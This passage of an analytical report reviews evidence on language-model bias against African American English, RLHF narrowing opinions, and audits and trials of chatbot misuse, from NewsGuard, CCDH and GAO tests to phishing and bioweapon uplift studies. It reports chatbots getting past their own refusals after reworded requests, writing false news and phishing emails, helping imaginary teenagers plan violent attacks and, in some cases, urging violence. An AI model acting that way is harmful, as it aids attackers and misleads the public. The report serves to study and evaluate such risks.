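RLHF could easily miss this problem. Contractors compare answers to a request, and an openly racist answer is easy to mark down. But a biased judgement of one applicant looks reasonable unless someone also sees the judgement of an identical applicant who writes differently. Hofmann and colleagues note that common datasets for human feedback contain no examples that teach equal treatment of standard English and African American English. Preference models may even make the bias worse. Mire and colleagues, cited by Haq and Saldías, report that these models often favour standard English and are about 4% less accurate on African American English.

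### Dialect in newer models

Tests in 2026 confirm that the prejudice persists. Törnberg (2026) ran the broadest, reported in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, on 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 35 pairs of short texts, one in African American English and the other in standard American English, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them.

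All 19 models were less likely to call the dialect version professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. They were also less likely to judge its writer educated, by 69 points, or hireable, by 31 points. Sixteen models rated the writer less intelligent, and the average gap across all 19 was 18 points.

The gap in intelligence ratings is better evidence of prejudice than the largest gaps, because grammar that follows different rules reveals nothing about intelligence. Ratings of professionalism may reflect how employers usually react to informal writing, and any slang might lower them. Törnberg added the dialect features himself from a list, so his texts may be less natural than real tweets. Hofmann and colleagues used real tweets and found prejudice in the same direction.

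Other measurements give much smaller effects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models with 260 sentences in four varieties of English, two of them Nigerian. They measured how likely each model was to use positive or negative words to describe the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. On average, African American English made the negative words about 17% more probable than standard American English did. A model's word probabilities could shift this way without changing any of its decisions.

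Abdullah and Orji also measured how much the probabilities moved when speakers differed only in something trivial, such as whether they liked red or blue. Changing the dialect had only a modestly larger effect. It also made both words in some pairs of opposites more likely, as when Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet". This looks more like uncertainty about an unfamiliar variety than a stereotype, and both Pidgin and African American English were indeed much harder for the models to predict than standard English. With African American English, however, the probability of the negative word in such a pair usually rose more.

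Nigerian Standard English, the country's prestigious variety, had the opposite effect and made negative words less likely than American English did. When models judged its speakers as neighbours and roommates, the detailed results show fewer negative associations in both settings and almost no change in positive ones. Abdullah and Orji wrongly claim that models disfavoured its speakers in these settings, because they averaged positive and negative words together and so counted a fall in negative words as a penalty. The results for the two Nigerian varieties are therefore good evidence that a variety's prestige matters as well as the speaker's race, although a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers only checked them.

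*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Three models, from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI, rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the dialects' ratings grew when a model saw both versions at once. Employers often compare applicants, so testing one text at a time would underestimate the problem in hiring.

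The gap grew again when the prompt named the dialects. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models gave kinder answers when prompts openly mentioned race. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet with the name of its dialect. RLHF may have taught models to speak well of the group without changing how they respond to the dialect's name.

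Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them. A developer who uses this kind of training would therefore have to check that it works in the setting where people will use the model.

### Names and hiring

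Employers in the United States have often called back fewer applicants with names common among minorities. In a second experiment, Törnberg tested whether models show a similar bias. He inserted names associated with Black, Arab, Asian, Hispanic or white Americans into 211 short biographies and asked the models 39 yes-or-no questions about the person.

All 19 models were more likely to call a person with a Black or Arab name hireable than a person with a white name, by 3 points for Black names and 8 for Arab names. On other questions, people with minority names fared worse. Eighteen models were less likely to call a person with a Black name self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. The models rated people with Asian names higher on intelligence but lower on confidence and leadership.

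Most of these differences are small. Törnberg tested 2,964 combinations of model, group and question, and only 116 had a statistically significant effect. Agreement among 18 or 19 models makes a common tendency more believable, but it is weaker evidence than 19 separate experiments would be because all the models received the same names and biographies.

Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected for the kind of discrimination that outsiders test most often. Journalists and regulators know to swap the name on a CV and compare the results, which is easy to do. Dialect is harder to test, and the hireability penalty for African American English was 31 points. His explanation fits both results, but he didn't test it by comparing the models before and after safety training. Whether or not he is right, an employer who checked a model only with names would see a slight preference for Black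 applicants and could miss the large penalty for those who wrote in African American English.

Dialect also affects the toxicity scores that researchers use to measure offensive text. Eighteen of the 19 models were more likely, by 9 points on average, to label a message toxic if it was in African American English. Abdullah and Orji cite 2021 work by Halevy and colleagues, who found a similar bias in dedicated toxicity detectors and reported that standard corrections didn't remove it.

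This could inflate some of the persona results. Deshpande and colleagues report that toxicity roughly tripled when ChatGPT spoke as the boxer Muhammad Ali. Their published example both imitates his dialect and insults people, and both may have raised the score. Dialect is unlikely to explain the much higher scores for "a terrible person", a persona with no particular dialect. Human ratings of a sample would be better evidence than the scores alone for comparing personas that write very differently.

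### Whose opinions a model gives

A text can be one-sided without insulting anyone or making a decision about them. Chatbots were already giving opinions before ChatGPT came out. Sparrow, a model from the British AI company DeepMind, produced answers opposing the death penalty, and Anthropic's models produced answers denying that AI threatened humanity's existence. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied which people's views such answers match.

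They took 1,498 questions on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The surveys let them compare a model's answers with those of different groups. They could also check whether a model reflected disagreement within a group, since Democrats, for example, don't all give the same answer.

Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, when the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 was asked about Joe Biden, its answers expressed approval more than 99% of the time. No large group of voters is that unanimous, including Democrats, among whom Biden was popular.

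RLHF can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity even if it works as intended. Suppose that 60% of contractors prefer answer A to answer B. An accurate preference model would score A higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41. In theory, a fully trained model then has

new odds of A = old odds × e^(score difference / β),

where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the instruction-tuned version. If the old odds were even and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1. The model would give answer A 98% of the time, although four in ten contractors preferred B. Real training is messier than this, but it pushes in the same direction, because the model earns more by giving the more popular answer every time than by reflecting the split.

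The direction of the slant depends on who provides the feedback. Ouyang and colleagues describe their contractors as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers' own preferences also influenced the model, because they wrote the contractors' instructions and settled doubtful cases. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The team acknowledges that none of these groups represents the public.

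A survey is a limited test of how one-sided a chatbot is in use, because the model has to choose from a list, whereas someone who asks about abortion in a conversation may get a summary of both sides. A model could pick the liberal option on every question and still write a fair essay, or give balanced survey answers and write a slanted one. The Pew questions also concern American opinion, and ChatGPT's answer about who owns Kunashir changed with the language of the question, so the results may not hold for other countries or languages. The survey results are good evidence that RLHF narrows the range of opinions a model gives, but weaker evidence about the slant of its ordinary answers. Finding out whether slanted answers change anyone's mind would require trials with people.

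The 99% figure also describes a 2022 model, and current models may lean differently or refuse to take sides. More recent evidence suggests that an answer's tone can depend on who seems to be asking. When Haq and Saldías wrote their instructions in African American or Singaporean English, the two models wrote more negatively about the subject, particularly on politics and religion. The experiment doesn't show whether these answers leaned left or right, and the researchers imitated the dialects instead of recruiting native speakers. But the results are a reason to repeat political tests with different kinds of users, since a single questionnaire in standard English would miss such differences.

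Ouyang and colleagues doubt that one model could satisfy everyone. They suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, so that people with different values could use different versions. This would reduce the influence of one small set of contractors, but someone would still have to decide which groups get a version and what to do when a group's preferences include prejudice against another group.

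## Outside audits of public chatbots

An audit tests a chatbot as the public gets it, through an ordinary account. The answers depend partly on the model's training, but the company may also give the model standing instructions, filter requests and answers, connect it to web search or suspend accounts that look suspicious. Many of the experiments on refusals and bias left out these additions because the researchers sent their prompts straight to a model. Filters can make a product safer than the model inside it, while web search can make it less reliable by letting it repeat new falsehoods from the web.

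### NewsGuard's false news stories

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, audited ChatGPT less than two months after its release. For *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader* (January 2023), its analysts picked 100 stories from its catalogue of debunked news stories. They chose ones that had spread before 2022 because ChatGPT's training data mostly ended in 2021. They asked ChatGPT to write articles, essays and television scripts presenting each story as true, sometimes in the voice of a known conspiracy theorist or a state broadcaster.

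ChatGPT wrote 80 of the 100 false stories and declined to write others, including one claiming that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Some stories took the analysts as many as five attempts, so 80% is the share of stories a persistent user could get. The share of single requests that succeeded must have been lower.

In March 2023, NewsGuard asked GPT-4, which had just become available to paying ChatGPT users, to write the same 100 stories. It wrote all of them, including 20 that had been declined in the earlier test, and generally gave more detail and fewer warnings. Chance is a poor explanation for the change. If each change had been equally likely in either direction, all 20 would go the same way about twice in a million tries.

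NewsGuard's result is consistent with OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was more truthful than GPT-3.5. OpenAI's factual tests measured what the model claims when someone asks a sincere question, whereas NewsGuard asked it to write propaganda. A model that follows instructions more faithfully will write better propaganda unless its developer has trained it to refuse such requests.

NewsGuard repeated the exercise in August 2023 and got 98 false stories out of 100 from ChatGPT with GPT-4, and 80 from Google's chatbot, Bard. It changed its method for the monthly *AI False Claims Monitor*, which it started in 2024 and which tested ten chatbots on ten false claims. Analysts gave each chatbot 30 prompts, three for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who openly wanted to spread it.

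| NewsGuard test | Products | False claims | Kind of prompt | Share with false content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 100 | Requests to write the false story | 80% |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | The same 100 | The same | 100% |
| August 2023 | ChatGPT (GPT-4) / Bard | 100 | Requests to write the false story | 98% / 80% |
| August 2024 | Ten chatbots | 10 | Neutral, leading and malicious | 18% |
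| August 2025 | Ten chatbots | 10 | Neutral, leading and malicious | 35% |

The drop from 98% to 18% is not evidence that chatbots improved, because the tests differed. Every 2023 prompt asked for the false story, but a third of the 2024 prompts were neutral questions, which a chatbot can answer correctly without refusing anything. The 2024 figures are also averages over ten products.

The two later figures come from audits with the same design, and NewsGuard presented them as a near doubling in one year. But the share of prompts that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period. Of the answers they did give in 2024, 26% contained the false claim (18 of every 69). If the chatbots had answered every prompt in 2025 with the same accuracy, the rate would still have risen from 18% to 26%. Roughly half of the increase comes from answering more questions and half from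 a larger share of false answers. NewsGuard's monthly reports have also used a "fail rate" that counts a non-answer as a failure. By that measure, the rate fell from 49% to 35%.

NewsGuard attributes the problem to web search. Chatbots used to decline questions about recent events, but once they could search the web, they answered from whatever they found, including sites set up to spread propaganda. This explanation fits the disappearance of non-answers. If it is right, much of the problem lies outside the model's training, and testing the model without search would miss it.

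The results for individual chatbots are imprecise. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims, Gemini 17%, ChatGPT and Meta AI 40%, Perplexity 47% and Inflection's chatbot 57%. Each chatbot received 30 prompts, so the gap between Claude and Gemini is two answers. The three prompts about each claim are also likely to succeed or fail together, which makes the test less informative than 30 independent questions would be. The claims also change from month to month, and harder claims will make every chatbot look worse.

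NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it licenses its ratings and its catalogue of false claims to technology companies, including AI developers, which can use them to reduce the failures its audits count. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but NewsGuard chose the claims, wrote the prompts and judged the answers, and outsiders can't rerun the tests on the full catalogue without a licence.

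### The Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, tested Bard shortly after Google opened it to the public in 2023, when Google was still describing it as an experiment. *Misinformation on Bard, Google's New AI Chat* (April 2023) reports that Bard wrote text promoting 78 of 100 false and harmful claims without contradicting them. The claims covered nine themes, including vaccines, climate change, the war in Ukraine, antisemitism and racism. Bard often declined at first but complied after the researchers changed the request.

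Four months later, NewsGuard reported a similar figure for Bard, 80%, but the two groups used different lists and criteria, so the similarity is partly luck and doesn't fully confirm the earlier result. Still, both audits found that someone who wanted false stories from Bard in 2023 could usually get them.

CCDH worked with CNN's investigative unit on a later audit about violence, published in March 2026. According to Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks*, the researchers tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025, posing as 13-year-olds in 18 scenarios set in the United States and Ireland. CCDH's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, lists school shootings, bombings of religious sites and assassinations among the attacks the imaginary users were planning.

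The researchers wrote prompts that gave reason to suspect the user. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the prompts contained racist cues, antisemitic ideas, political hostility or the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A question about where a politician works is harmless by itself, but less so from a child who has just expressed hatred of that politician. The audit therefore tested whether a chatbot would connect a practical question with what the user had already revealed, which fixed sets of single questions can't test.

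Eight of the ten products helped in more than half of their responses, with Perplexity assisting in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. The other two, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused more often than not. CCDH also counted how often each chatbot tried to talk the user out of violence. Only Claude did so consistently, in 76% of responses, and it often added the number of a crisis line.

Particle.news reports that the ten products together assisted the user in about 75% of responses and discouraged the user in about 12%. If every product answered the same number of prompts, Claude accounts for most of the discouragement, and the other nine averaged only about 5%. High assistance rates also extended beyond Perplexity and Meta AI. Claude and My AI assisted in less than half of their responses, so the remaining six products must have averaged at least 75%.

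Some chatbots went beyond assisting. According to CCDH's summary, DeepSeek wished a would-be attacker well. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven test cases. In two of them, it urged violence against a health insurance executive and a US senator, although the user had not asked for a method. A developer that measures only whether its model declines harmful requests could miss this kind of failure, because the user made no such request.

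CCDH counted help, a broad category. A school's address or a general description of a weapon can be useful to an attacker but also available to anyone with a search engine. Wan and colleagues' distinction between compliance and consequence is relevant because the audit is good evidence that most products kept answering when there was reason to stop, but weaker evidence that the answers made an attack more likely to succeed. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told IBTimes UK that within minutes a user could move from a vague impulse to a "more detailed, actionable plan". The audit could not show this happening because it involved no real users with such impulses.

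Comparisons between products are more reliable than the overall level, since all ten were tested on the same 18 scenarios. Easier scenarios or less obvious cues would have changed every product's rate, perhaps by a lot. The difference between Perplexity and Meta AI is too small to matter, but the gap between either of them and Claude is far too large for judging errors to explain. That gap also shows that a company could build a product that usually detected the danger.

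The companies replied that they had updated their systems since the tests. This is plausible, since published failures are easy to fix one by one. Confirming it would require a second round of tests with new scenarios, because a company could pass the old ones by training its system on them.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

CCDH's researchers posed as users whom a careful product should stop. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined whether determined adults could get past the safeguards of the most popular products. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO finished the report in October and released it on 18 November.

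Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the work. GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose the four products, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and two to a scenario about damaging the electrical grid. Its investigators posed as ordinary users, and the companies did not know about the tests. The report doesn't identify which product gave which answers, and it withholds the prompts and the methods investigators used to get past safeguards.

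All four products supplied information that could help with an attack, each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO found that each suggested a method and specific targets. Three of them also suggested timing, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Every product refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators still got the information they wanted.

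Some of these safeguards acted too late to help. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended, and that two products deleted parts of the chat history. The investigators could not tell whether the deletions were a safety measure or a malfunction. An outside audit can detect such events, which never appear in a test of the model alone, but it cannot establish their cause.

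#### Who judged the plans

The agency had specialists assess the answers, which most audits don't do. It checked the information through its own research, visits to the sites and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, the director responsible for the work, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander had read the instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate. Other experts told the agency that the attacks on the grid would have had an effect. Such assessments are much better evidence than a crowd worker's opinion that an answer looks like instructions.

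The experts found flaws in the plans. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions a map with misplaced roads and high walls that would have hidden a target. IBTimes UK adds a proposed attack date that did not match any scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bomb plans contained no invented facts. That claim would be too strong if the wrong date came from one of them.

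The agency called the plans "largely viable" but acknowledged limits to that judgement. Its staff did not test every instruction and changed some checks for safety reasons. An attack's success would also depend on factors other than the information in the answers, such as whether the attacker could get the materials unnoticed.

It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. According to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently distinguish among the three. The agency replied that it had described its method and that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information usable in an attack. Both statements can be true. A bomb squad commander who approves a finished plan confirms that it would work, but not which parts a novice would have had to supply.

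The tests don't quite support Senator Hassan's statement that a terrorist could log on and leave in under 12 hours with a "concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. Professional investigators ran them, and the agency said the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience. An inexperienced person might take much longer, or accept the map with the misplaced roads.

#### What four tests can establish

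One success per product shows that each product's safeguards could fail in spring 2026, but it gives almost no information about how often they fail. At the 95% confidence level, one success in one test is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The agency agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, that the results held for one point in time, and that they did not support comparisons between products. Products tested with different scenarios would be hard to compare even with many more trials.

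OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and judged that three, or about 1%, fell short of its policies, FedScoop reports. Representatives of one company also told the agency that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh responded that the investigators still "got the nefarious information".

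A 1% failure rate, which a developer could fairly call low, can be enough for an attacker who keeps asking, and a response that complies with the company's policy may still be useful to him. Attack success rates per request are therefore a poor measure of what a patient person can obtain over several hours. OpenAI's figure also depends on its own interpretation of its policies, which nobody outside the company has checked.

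OpenAI then replayed the requests on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The new model generally refused or offered safer alternatives more often, and it refused the requests behind the three responses that OpenAI had faulted. The agency did not verify these results. A replay is also an easier test than the original, in which the investigators could change tactics after a refusal.

The other three companies also said their products had improved since the tests. Google noted that the agency had used earlier models. In a comment quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it had strengthened every layer of its system, including by training the model to refuse criminal requests whose intent is hidden. Anthropic described additional protections and did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful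 content out of an AI system. It said it could not verify the findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them.

Withholding the prompts makes it harder for people to copy the tests, but it also leaves readers unable to check the work. It slows repairs too, unless the agency shares the prompts privately with the companies.

### Whether the information was new

Anthropic objected mainly that the agency had set no baseline. Without a comparison group that plans the same attack using only a search engine, the tests can't measure uplift. The agency agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but told Anthropic that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope.

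In the report, quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), the agency writes that the details "were not novel" and that many were on the internet, but that plans which could have taken weeks or months took hours. It adds that the chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

The agency's concession that the details were not novel is credible, since it weakens the agency's own case. The estimate of weeks or months is harder to assess. Investigators with experience of such work may have a good sense of how long planning takes, and OpenAI's testers also found that GPT-4 saved them time compared with search engines, though only hours. But nobody in the 2026 tests worked without a chatbot, so there is no comparison to support either the estimate or the claim about new ideas. The claim about new ideas may be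 more important, because a person can make up for slow research with patience but can't search for something he hasn't thought of.

The imaginary users in CCDH's audit were 13, and information that an investigator already knows may be new to a child. The same answer could give one user no uplift and another a good deal, so even a perfect check of whether the facts were already public would not show how much the answer helped a particular user. Measuring that takes trials with the relevant kind of human participants, and no researcher could ethically run a realistic trial on violence by children.

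### How often ordinary users meet such answers

Auditors choose their requests to find faults, so their rates can't be read as the experience of a typical user. What a typical user meets depends on what people ask:

share of conversations with a bad answer = sum over all kinds of request of (share of conversations of that kind × failure rate for that kind).

An audit estimates how often a chatbot fails on each kind of prompt, but not how often real users send each kind. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in response to 10% of neutral questions, 30% of leading ones and 65% of malicious requests. NewsGuard weights the three kinds equally, so it would report a rate of 35%. If 95% of the people who ask about the claim do so neutrally, 4% ask leading questions and 1% are malicious, the rate among these users is about 11%. Most conversations don't involve a false news story, so the rate across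 all conversations would be far lower.

The low figure isn't necessarily reassuring, because the best rate to use depends on who could do the damage. NewsGuard said in January 2023 that it aimed to show what propagandists could do with ChatGPT, and the rate for malicious requests is the right one for that purpose. One propagandist can publish a chatbot's output to thousands of readers who have never used one. So few users plan violence that an average over all users would hide them.

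Safeguards may also differ between users. SpaceXAI told the agency that it varies moderation by type of account, and that it considers the paid American accounts the investigators used lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, the investigators may have faced lighter moderation when testing Grok than many of its users do. This is only a partial defence, because an attacker could buy the same kind of account. But if moderation does vary this way, an audit's results are specific to the type of account tested as well as the date.

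Auditors could improve their estimates by testing several kinds of account and repeating each request many times. They would still need to know how many people ask each kind of question, and the companies hold the conversations that auditors could use to find out.

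## Trials with human participants

The audits could not measure uplift because they had no comparison group. In a controlled trial, researchers create one by randomly assigning people to do the same task with or without a model, then compare the results. They have run such trials in biology, and similar experiments on phishing and persuasion.

### How a trial measures uplift

Suppose 100 people attempt a task with a chatbot and the web, and 30 succeed. Their chat logs may be full of relevant instructions, but we can't tell from the logs how many of the 30 needed those instructions. If 25 of another 100 people succeed with the web alone, the chatbot accounts for only about five of the 30 successes.

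uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Researchers often divide the two rates instead, which gives a risk ratio, here 30/25 = 1.2. A ratio does not show how common success is. Doubling a rate of 1% adds one success per 100 people, while doubling a rate of 30% adds 30.

Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and motivation. If people could choose their group, the more capable ones might prefer the chatbot, and their ability would look like uplift.

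The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. For someone planning an attack, the alternative to a chatbot is usually a search engine. For a scammer, it might be a stock email or an experienced con artist, and a model could be far better than the stock email but no better than the con artist.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) explains why having experts grade the model's answers directly isn't enough, though it would be much easier than running a trial. People adapt their questions, correct the model's mistakes and follow up on its answers, so they may get more help from it than its answers to a fixed list of questions would suggest. Novices may get less, because they might not notice mistakes like those OpenAI's testers found in GPT-4's answers about weapons.

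### Phishing emails

Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to one person. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write tailored emails to more than 600 British members of parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages. Each email cost a fraction of a cent. He estimated that a hacker could use Claude to write 1,000 of them for $10 in under two hours.

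Hazell argues that criminals can afford to send tailored messages to anyone if the research and writing cost almost nothing. When a person has to research each victim, such messages are worth the effort only if the victim is rich or powerful. His figures support the claim about cost, but he sent none of the emails, so the figures don't show how many people would have fallen for them. He considered the emails realistic but admits that parts were exaggerated or contrived.

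Hazell also cites a security company that saw a 135% rise in new kinds of social engineering attack among its customers between January and February 2023. The company attributed the rise to chatbots such as ChatGPT. A change over one month could have many causes, so this is weak evidence.

#### Sending the emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to human participants in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants expected targeted marketing emails and learned the real purpose afterwards. The team randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

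| Email | How the team produced it | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | Adapted an existing spam email until it got past spam filters | 12% |
| Human experts | Wrote one email to suit everyone in the group | 54% |
| Model alone | Had an automated tool research each person and write to them | 54% |
| Model and human | Used the same tool, but corrected its work where necessary | 56% |

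The model's emails did better than the spam by 42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 19 to 65). Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in groups of this size.

Heiding and colleagues also conclude that the model performed on par with human experts. The evidence for this is weaker, because with 25 people in each group the true click rates could differ by nearly 28 percentage points in either direction. The emails also differed in content, since the experts wrote a single invitation to join a research project, while the model mentioned each person's work. Personal details increased trust for about 40% of the people in the model groups who explained their reaction, compared with about 20% in the expert group. An expert who had researched each recipient might have done better than the model.

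However, the expert would have needed much more time. When the researchers did the tool's work by hand for four people, it took them an average of 34 minutes per person. Checking and correcting the model's work took less than three minutes, and an unchecked email cost about four cents. With the tool, a scammer who already writes convincing emails might therefore get no more clicks per email, but could send about 12 times as many emails in the same time. This measurement supports the economic half of Hazell's argument, though it is based on only four people.

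Real victims would probably click less often than the participants, who had signed up to receive emails. Participants had also told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked, which helped the tool find the right person. But only 60 of the 101 claimed their reward within a week or clicked a link, so some of the others may never have seen the email. The experiment ended at the click, whereas a criminal would still have to obtain a password or payment.

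Most models refused when the team openly asked for a phishing email, but a small change in wording was usually enough to get one. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. A model that refused to write anything a scammer could use would also refuse a lot of ordinary business correspondence.

Models can also help catch phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had written the emails, detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 18%, which would make an email filter unusable.

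#### Older volunteers

In 2025, Heiding worked with the news agency Reuters to test chatbot-written phishing emails on older people. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails, then picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, about 11% of the 108 volunteers clicked on a link. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) adds that the volunteers belonged to a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and that each received one to three emails.

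The test had no comparison group. Reuters instead cites a 5.8% success rate for fake scam emails that clients of Proofpoint, a security company, send to their own employees. The share of volunteers who clicked was about twice as high, but Proofpoint's figure is a rate per email. If each of the 12 volunteers who clicked did so once, and volunteers received two emails on average, the rate per email was 5.6%. Employees and retired people may also react differently to the same message.

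The test is good evidence that emails written by widely used chatbots can deceive some older people, but it provides no evidence that they deceive more older people than a scammer's own emails would. As Reuters acknowledges, the test also doesn't rank the chatbots. Five of the nine emails drew all the clicks, and there were only about a dozen, too few to compare five products.

### Planning a biological attack

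*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the first widely discussed test in biology, which took place in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and gave advice on getting materials and hiring outside help. Soice, Rocha and colleagues conclude that chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents.

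The exercise can't support a conclusion that strong, because nobody did the same task without a chatbot and so uplift wasn't measured. Much of the chatbots' help consisted of pointing participants to published papers, which they might also have found with a search engine. Soice and colleagues remark that the published instructions are so detailed that a chatbot hardly needs to explain them. If so, the chatbots mainly helped by telling beginners what to look for, and these beginners had already heard experts discuss the subject in their course.

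The chatbots also left out an important obstacle to making one of the viruses, and a layperson would probably not have noticed the omission. None of the participants did laboratory work. The paper describes the class as a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment.

#### RAND's teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the American research organisation RAND, added the missing comparison with people who lacked a model. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a model, either A or B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

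Eight experts rated the plans from 1 to 9, half of them judging the biology and half the operation. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings into a viability score:

viability = √(biology rating × operation rating).

This formula penalises a plan with one very weak part, because an attack needs both the biology and the operation to work. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.5 for the operation, which gave it a viability score of 2.4. A simple average would have been 2.9.

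The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, those with model A 3.64 and those with model B 2.96. Overall, the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experts considered none of the plans satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning a biological attack.

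With only 12 teams, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the models might have improved the plans by as much as 0.8 points on average. That would be a noticeable gain over a score of 3.52, but the plans would still be far from satisfactory.

The teams' own abilities seem to have mattered more than the models. Three extra teams, all with access to a model, worked on one of the scenarios. Two knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of all 15. The third team was skilled at getting around safeguards and had the highest score. But judging by its chat logs, it seems to have succeeded by reading scientific papers carefully, and its plan didn't go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

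Refusals also affected the result. Model A refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the web. Model B refused less often, but its teams had to spend time checking its answers. Both models had safeguards, and a model without them might have helped more.

#### OpenAI's question-answering trial

OpenAI published a larger trial in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each participant worked alone for up to five hours and answered five questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10.

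| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The gain in completeness may partly reflect how the answers were written, since models tend to write at length and people don't always write down everything they find. The biologists may have gained more because they asked better questions, or because OpenAI had given them a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students' version had its usual safeguards.

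GPT-4 saved no measurable time in the trial, although the specialists who tested it before release had reported that it saved them hours on some research. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because each trial question took only 20 to 30 minutes, leaving little time to save.

OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift". This fits the average scores, but the trial could have missed a larger uplift, since OpenAI says that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024) argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both trials' conclusions may be overstated. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, although its teams had only written plans.

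### A laboratory trial with novices

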